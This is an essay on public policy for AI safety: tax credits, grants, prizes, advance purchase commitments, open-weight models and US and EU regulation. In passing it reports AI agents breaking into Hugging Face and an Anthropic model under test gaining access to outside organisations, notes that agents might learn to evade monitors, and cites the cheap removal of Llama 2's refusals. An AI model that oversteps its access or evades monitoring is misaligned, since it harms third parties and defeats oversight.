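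Suppose a firm would spend $10 million a year on safety research without a tax credit, but raises its spending to $12 million when a credit refunds 20% of the total. The public pays $2.4 million for $2 million of extra research, because most of the credit goes to research the firm would have done anyway. Economists call the share of subsidised work that would not otherwise have happened the subsidy's additionality, which is one-sixth in this example.

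A government can limit the credit to spending above a baseline. With a baseline of $10 million, the firm still gets back 20 cents of each extra dollar, so it should still spend $12 million. The credit now costs the public only $0.4 million.

Officials don't know what the firm would have spent without the credit. If its research budget would have grown to $15 million anyway and the credit raises it to $18 million, the public pays $1.6 million for $3 million of extra research. A firm that would have spent only $7 million gets nothing for its first $3 million of extra research, so it will probably do none.

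Another problem is that a baseline set by the firm's own past spending gives it little incentive to spend more. If the baseline is the average of the previous three years, an extra dollar of research earns 20 cents now but raises each of the next three baselines by a third of a dollar. The firm therefore loses 20 cents of later credits and gains almost nothing overall. The original American research credit of 1981 had this flaw, and Congress changed the baseline in 1989.

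Research tax credits can have large effects. In 2008, Britain extended better terms for its credit to more medium-sized firms. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, found that firms just small enough to qualify did much more research and took out more patents as a result. Such firms are often short of money, which may explain the strong response, so the richest AI developers might respond less. A young developer that makes a loss owes no tax on profits, so a credit would help it now only if the government paid the credit in cash.

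Grant-makers can ask applicants directly whether their projects depend on the funding. The Challenge Fund described in AISI's *Grants* offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that would not happen without the money. Under the *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, normally pays up to half of a project's cost, but will consider up to 70% if the project would not go ahead at a lower rate. These rules probably deter some unnecessary applications, but every applicant has a reason to claim that it needs the money.

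### When safety work also improves the product

A tax credit for safety research must define safety research. Training a model to report that it has not finished a task makes it safer, but also easier to sell. A developer might do that work to please its customers and then claim the tax credit for it.

According to Arbel, the most serious objection to AI safety subsidies is that developers could divert them to making their models more capable. He notes that scores on many safety tests tend to rise with a model's general ability. But he argues that developers already have strong incentives to spend on capability, so they would gain little from an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy, and could damage their reputations.

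But a firm can also relabel its existing work as safety work without diverting any money. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese tax cut for firms that spent enough on research. They estimated that about a quarter of the research spending firms reported was really other expenses, relabelled. Relabelling would be even easier with safety, because it is a vaguer category than research.

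Officials could restrict the tax credit to work with little commercial value, such as letting outsiders attack a model and publishing what they find. Requiring companies to publish would also make sense, because the reason for the subsidy is that rivals can copy the work. But a narrow definition would exclude some of the most useful safety work, because that work also improves the product.

### Grants in Britain, Canada and the EU

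Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications and gave grants to 60 projects. One project, at the nonprofit LawZero, pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them. In another, a Stanford team is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

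The demand suggests that researchers had plenty of work that nobody was funding. In February the institute announced that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". Universities cannot easily hire people for a new field when funding plans change like this.

Winners can also get computing time, which matters because experiments on large models are expensive. Private firms offer some computing time too. In August 2026 the AI developer Thinking Machines announced credits of up to $50,000 on its own service for safety research on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists the topics it favours.

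**Testing tools.** In September 2025 the British government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund is meant to pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes of new ways to check AI systems, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows £10.5 million going to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) over four years, without a competition. NPL calls its new centre "a cornerstone" of the fund. If the contract comes out of the £11 million, little is left for anyone else.

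A national measurement laboratory is a sensible place to develop tests that auditors could share. But the contract's published targets are undemanding. They include three research outputs a year, and three joint projects or industry events in total. The laboratory could meet those targets even if no auditor adopted any of its tests.

**Mathematical guarantees.** ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, has committed £59 million to a programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. It planned to give £18 million of this to a nonprofit that would develop AI with provable safety guarantees, but cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the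 abilities ARIA had meant to fund.

This was a judgement about whether ARIA's funding would achieve something that wouldn't happen without it, and ARIA deserves credit for acting on it. The programme now develops free tools that help AI agents write software along with a mathematical proof that it works as specified. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their next models on tasks made with these tools. This training might make the models' code more reliable, but it would also make the models more capable, even though the programme is devoted to safety.

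In 2024, Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years for research grants and the institute's own work. Canada also contributes to the Alignment Project. The EU and its member states have put more than €220 million into facilities where firms can test AI products for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, with lower prices for small firms. These facilities are better suited to testing products such as crop-spraying robots than general-purpose models. The AI Act also requires certifiers to charge small firms less for conformity assessments.

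### A prize for finding and fixing software flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Its AI Cyber Challenge drew 42 entrants, and DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the seven finalists. The top three in the August 2025 final won another $8.5 million between them. DARPA had also given small businesses $7 million to help them enter, bringing the total to $29.5 million.

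The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real programs. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

The scoring shows that a prize has to define success carefully. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a repair earned up to six points and proof of a flaw at most two, because a repair saves a programmer more time. Wrong answers reduced a team's score, and this penalty moved the security company Theori from ahead of its rival Trail of Bits to behind it.

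But automatic scoring can accept faulty repairs. Zhang and colleagues separately ran two AI repair tools on the planted flaws and had experts read the results. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's were wrong.

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems for anyone to use. Yet more than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on cloud computing arrangements that the organisers had since shut down. The teams had earned points for finding and fixing flaws, not for making their systems easy to reuse. After Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown flaws in eight widely used projects.

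DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H addressed part of this problem with a second, smaller prize, setting aside $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the teams found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Operators of infrastructure such as power and water have been slower to adopt the tools, and Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

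This is the best example so far of public funding for AI safety improving products that people use. But it used AI to make other software more secure, not to make AI models more honest or easier to control. A similar prize for honesty would need a test that models could not detect, and evaluators do not yet have a reliable one.

### Public budgets beside private investment

| Programme | Budget | Approximate value in dollars |
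|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from private funders | $35 million |
| UK AI assurance fund | £11 million | $14 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $77 million |
| AI Cyber Challenge, both sets of prizes | $30 million | $30 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | $36 million |
| EU testing facilities | €220 million | $240 million |

These add up to about $430 million, mostly spread over several years. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), estimates that AI investment this year will exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy. The thirtieth-largest economy produces more than $400 billion a year. Even if governments spent the whole $430 million in one year, it would be only about 0.1% of that investment.

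The comparison is rough because most private investment pays for data centres and chips, and the table leaves out general science grants and most government testing bodies. Firms' spending on safety research would be a better comparison, but they rarely publish it. Still, public money on this scale can fund ideas and tests but cannot replace much of the developers' own safety work.

Britain also spends far more on building its AI industry than on these safety programmes. *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, a note on the US government's trade website, puts the Sovereign AI programme at £500 million, about five times the total of the three British budgets in the table.

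### Promising to buy a product that does not exist yet

Under an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product if somebody makes one that meets a stated standard. The best-tested example is a commitment to buy a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which kills many young children in poor countries. Drug companies had little reason to build factories to supply people who could not pay much.

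In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund for the vaccine. Companies had to sell it to poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, they received an extra $3.50 on some of the early doses. A company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, could earn up to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

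*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three pneumococcal vaccines reached the market and more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries also caught up with richer ones in coverage about five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. The first two pneumococcal vaccines were already close to completion in 2009, so the commitment probably did more to expand supply than to bring about their invention.

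An AI version might promise $100 million for a monitoring tool that catches 95% of agents' attempts to leave a test environment, with few false alarms. The vaccine's sponsors could rely on clinical trials and an established approval process, but a buyer of AI monitoring would have to design its own test. Agents might also learn to evade the tool a month after it passed. The approach would therefore work best for products whose performance is stable, such as secure computers for testing dangerous models.

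Britain already buys AI technology that suppliers have yet to develop, but for purposes other than AI safety. In December 2026, the companies Doubleword and Arondite won the first two contracts under a £180 million scheme (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026). The government presents the contracts as a way to improve defence and save money (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

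### The argument for "catalytic regulation"

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, calls a package of tax credits, purchasing advantages and public honours for safety "catalytic regulation". His argument starts from American politics, where the federal government sees AI as a race with China and the industry resists even light rules. A senator can vote for a tax credit without voting to restrict an American company. He also thinks that rewards would produce the knowledge needed to write good rules later, and that the practices they encourage could become the "reasonable care" that courts expect of everyone.

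Arbel argues that a tax credit would change how rich developers spend additional money, even though they can already afford safety research. He says OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave the team only 1–2%. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of new drugs. However, the Act also gave each drug seven years without direct competition, so the credit was only part of the reward. A similar monopoly on a safety method would prevent other developers who need the method from using it.

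Arbel calls his measures low-cost, which is plausible for medals and a capped research credit but much less so for his proposed credit for customers who buy certified AI. That credit might refund 10% of their spending, and most of them would have bought an AI service anyway. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put revenue growth for the most advanced models at over 400% in a year. If the credit cost $1 billion in its first year and sales kept growing at that rate, it would cost more than $5 billion in its second.

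Subsidies create a risk of capture, because the firms that receive them have a strong interest in how officials define safety and will prefer criteria they already meet. Private funding creates a related risk. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. It is fair for these companies to help pay for research they will use, but researchers who hope for another grant might avoid questions that embarrass the funders. There is no evidence that this has happened.

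Arbel argues that firms cannot easily fake prestige. He cites an American programme that lets exceptionally safe workplaces fly a special flag. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but the flag may explain little of the difference because safe workplaces are more likely to apply. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that some members had kept their status after fatal accidents and that others had above-average injury rates. The judges of an AI safety medal would also need to be willing to revoke it.

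Arbel is probably right that Congress would find rewards easier to pass than mandates. This may not hold everywhere, since Illinois passed compulsory audits in 2026. Rewards are also easy to withdraw. In 2017 Congress cut the orphan drug credit from 50% of the cost of clinical trials to 25%.

### From funded research to products in use

None of the three British programmes has yet reported that a leading developer uses a method it funded in a commercial model. This is unsurprising, since the Alignment Project's first grants are less than a year old. ARIA reports that one of its teams, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and is now building tools with industrial partners.

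Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. A research grant, for example, would not have made OpenAI run its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

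## Limits set by borders, open-weight models and weak regulators

A government can pay for a better safety method, but it has few ways to make a foreign developer use that method, especially if the developer gives its model away. Suppose the software company behind the bank's assistant stops buying access to an American model and downloads a free Chinese one. The company never deals with the developer and only accepts a public licence that disclaims nearly all of the developer's responsibility.

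### Which firms a government can still reach

| How people use the foreign model | Who is within reach | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own paid service | The developer, the software company and the bank | It can lose customers or access to the market |
| As a download on rented computers | The cloud host, the software company and the bank | Little |
| As a download on a fraudster's own computer | The fraudster, if the police can find him | None |

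When the software company runs the downloaded model on rented computers, most incentives still apply to the finished assistant. A public agency can refuse to buy it, an assessor can test it, and an injured customer in the EU can sue the software company as the assistant's manufacturer. The customer might also have a claim against the model's developer, but a judgment would be hard to collect from a firm with no money or property in the EU.

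The pressure mostly stops at the software company. In the earlier example, 1,000 deployers could fund a developer's 400,000-euro fix by paying a higher price for the model, but not if the model is free. One deployer could commission the fix itself, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but it would bear the whole cost. If it shared the repaired version, the other 999 could use it for free. A government or an insurer could pay instead, without asking the developer, so borders limit public funding less than they limit the other policy tools.

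Hosts are the other point of control, because they can refuse to run a model or, like Hugging Face, stop distributing it. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to look harder at companies that host Chinese open-weight models (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But neither a host nor the Commission can recall the copies that people already have.

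The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. If the gap is six months and an American developer trains its newest model to refuse to write attack code, a criminal can wait six months and download a model with similar skills. That model may also refuse, but refusals are cheap to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed nearly all of them from Meta's largest Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse, which helps a lot if defenders use the time to repair their software but very little otherwise.

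### The case for lighter duties on open models

In August 2026, White House advisers told AI companies that the government's new voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now, according to the Chinese financial news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Through an open-weight alliance, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early limits on the models themselves. They say open models increase competition and help people defend computer systems, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

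Nvidia gains from the spread of open-weight models because it sells the chips that run them, but some of the safety benefits are real. The bank can keep using the exact version it tested, which none of the six providers in *Auditing a Moving Target* would guarantee. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. Researchers can also study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, whereas METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in depended on an invitation from OpenAI.

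Some duties also make no sense for open models. A law that required developers to monitor every user would in effect ban publishing a model's parameters, because the developer cannot see who runs them. Before release, however, a developer could strip out the model's safeguards, test what remains, and keep the parameters private if the result is dangerous. This test would be an unreasonable burden for a small model that cannot do much harm, but it is much easier to justify for the strongest models, because the developer cannot undo a mistaken release. The EU's AI Act similarly denies its open-source exemptions to models that pose systemic risk.

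If a review exempts all open-weight models, a developer could also avoid it by publishing its model's parameters. Few would do so for that reason alone, because they would lose exclusive control of an expensive product. The larger gap is foreign developers that American purchasing rules and courts cannot reach. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wants the government to prioritize open-weight security and talks with China. An agreement with China could cover some of these developers.

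### State laws and federal pre-emption

The US federal and state governments also disagree about AI. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but can make it harder for states to keep one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it found too burdensome, and his administration considered using federal funding to pressure states. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law (Pillsbury, 2026).

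Congress could go further. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set up a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt some state laws. Illinois can keep its compulsory audits if federal rules are only a minimum. If the rules also bar states from requiring more, the audits could disappear even if no federal audit replaces them. A bill that pre-empted lawsuits as well as state regulations could remove most of the liability that developers now face, much as federal approval of a medical device defeated the patient's claim in *Riegel*.

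The leading developers want different rules. According to 高, OpenAI wants one national standard that replaces the states' rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggests getting California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws first and then having Congress adopt the result. That would explain why OpenAI supported California's audit laws while asking for federal ones. Anthropic wants compulsory tests and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. It opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. Google prefers voluntary audits, checked by an independent body with industry support and federal oversight.

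*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal provision by provision. OpenAI released the proposal in the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft, while its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders, so legislators had a developer's text in front of them from the start. Offering such a text isn't improper, but legislators without technical staff may find it easier to edit than to write a better one.

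### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. WilmerHale counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with a few races undecided. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least five Republicans. Trump opposes federal AI legislation. By the same count, Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto.

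A strong federal safety law therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident changes many Republicans' minds. Broad pre-emption without strong safeguards also looks unlikely, because Democrats can now block it. A compromise remains possible, perhaps one that exchanges some pre-emption for audits. In September the outgoing Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive" and said fast progress had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete.

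Congress can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects questions about how companies test and monitor their models, and advises companies to check that their voluntary promises match what they tell regulators. A subpoenaed email about a skipped test could embarrass a developer more than a small fine would. But hearings tend to follow public attention, and they set no standard that a careful developer could meet in advance.

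### Whether large markets set standards for others

A strict rule in one large market can change products elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules that companies find cheaper to follow everywhere. Microsoft, for example, offered the main rights in the EU's 2018 data protection law to its customers worldwide. The effect occurs only if the market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions would cost companies more than it saves.

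AI developers can sometimes avoid both conditions. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new Llama models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. Anthropic already sells the military a separate line of Claude. A rule about which questions a chatbot may answer is unlikely to spread far, because a developer can apply a different filter in each country. Rules about how a company assesses risks or secures its models should spread more easily, because a developer normally does this work once for all its customers. But developers that don't need EU or American customers can ignore even these rules.

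### The voluntary testing scheme

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach to testing the most powerful models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

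Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. These could be firms that protect power grids or banks, which fits the idea of giving defenders a head start. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the partners get the model, which may be well before the public release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

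The White House presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the companies could not photograph or scan the document and had to rely on memory. One source summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Fortune (2026) adds that much of the industry doesn't know which firms count as trusted partners. Open-source developers largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and an outsider will struggle to meet a standard that only its larger rivals have seen.

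Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, because they could also help foreign hackers, but not for the rules on who must report what or how a company can appeal.

The scheme can offer a developer advice, early warning of a dangerous ability and a say in who gets early access. The government's willingness to leave a developer's models unrestricted is more valuable, and the government can withdraw it. In mid-June, before the framework was finished, a Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, whose access officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a model as a security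 risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise calls the order voluntary "in form".

Suppose a 30-day review would cost a developer $60 million in lost profit, and the developer expects that refusing would bring a 10% chance of a later restriction costing $1 billion. Refusing would cost $100 million on average, so the developer takes part. But a $20 million safeguard is worth buying to avoid a restriction only if the developer can tell that it makes one less likely. When the standard is secret and officials can change their minds, the developer may benefit more from spending the money on lobbying. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and the order against Anthropic.

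A second voluntary agreement is public. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the agreement has no enforcement mechanism and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description. But because its promises are public, unlike those in the secret framework, investors can complain if a company skips its audits, and a state attorney general might sue the company for deception.

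Daws reports that the administration may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. A federal regulator and an insurer backed the nuclear operators' own inspection body, but an AI body would start without either.

### The money and independence of the US testing centre

The main US civilian body for testing AI models is small. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole budget would cover only the computing costs of about 25 inquiries like METR's into the Hugging Face break-in.

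The centre has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

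Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, or use them against a company it dislikes. After the dispute over Claude, Anthropic might reasonably doubt a bad result from testers who report to the president's staff. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That is plausible, since a body that can barely afford to test anything gains little from independence. Publishing the centre's methods and results would reduce the critics' worry whether or not its staff report to the White House, because outsiders could check the work. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public.

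### The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission has legal powers that CAISSI lacks, and it has begun to use the mildest of them. In October Henna Virkkunen announced that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The questions concern the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model under test gained access to three outside organisations. A company can be fined for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading answers, but not for leaving something out of a blog post.

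The European Commission had not begun formal investigations by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they could start in December or January. On the record, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt when the requests became public. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. That argument has some merit, because a developer has to assess a model's risks before selling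 it and the tests are part of that assessment. But the Commission would be fining a company for how it ran a test, which is close to what the exemption protects. If the companies contest a fine, the EU's courts will have to decide.

### The case for existing law and light rules

Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should lead Congress to pass a light law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Executive Order 14409 takes a similar approach by telling the attorney general to give priority to existing hacking and fraud laws when people use AI to commit those crimes. These laws apply to whoever misuses a model, including an open-weight one that no developer can monitor.

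Existing civil law is also starting to put pressure on developers. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, based partly on the state's computer crime law. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors who take this warning seriously may demand better controls before any legislature does.

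Weak regulators are another argument for light rules. If a centre with $10 million and no permanent head had to license every powerful model, it might delay safe ones for months and still miss a dangerous one. A government that penalises a developer for its contract terms might also abuse the power to license models.

But existing law doesn't fully cover the recent incidents. Hacking laws usually require intent, so they apply much more easily to a criminal who directs an agent to break in than to a company whose agent does so unprompted. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Courts and customers also need reliable information about models, which a testing centre could provide without the power to license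 them. Supporters of light rules therefore also have reason to want CAISSI to get more money and publish its results again.
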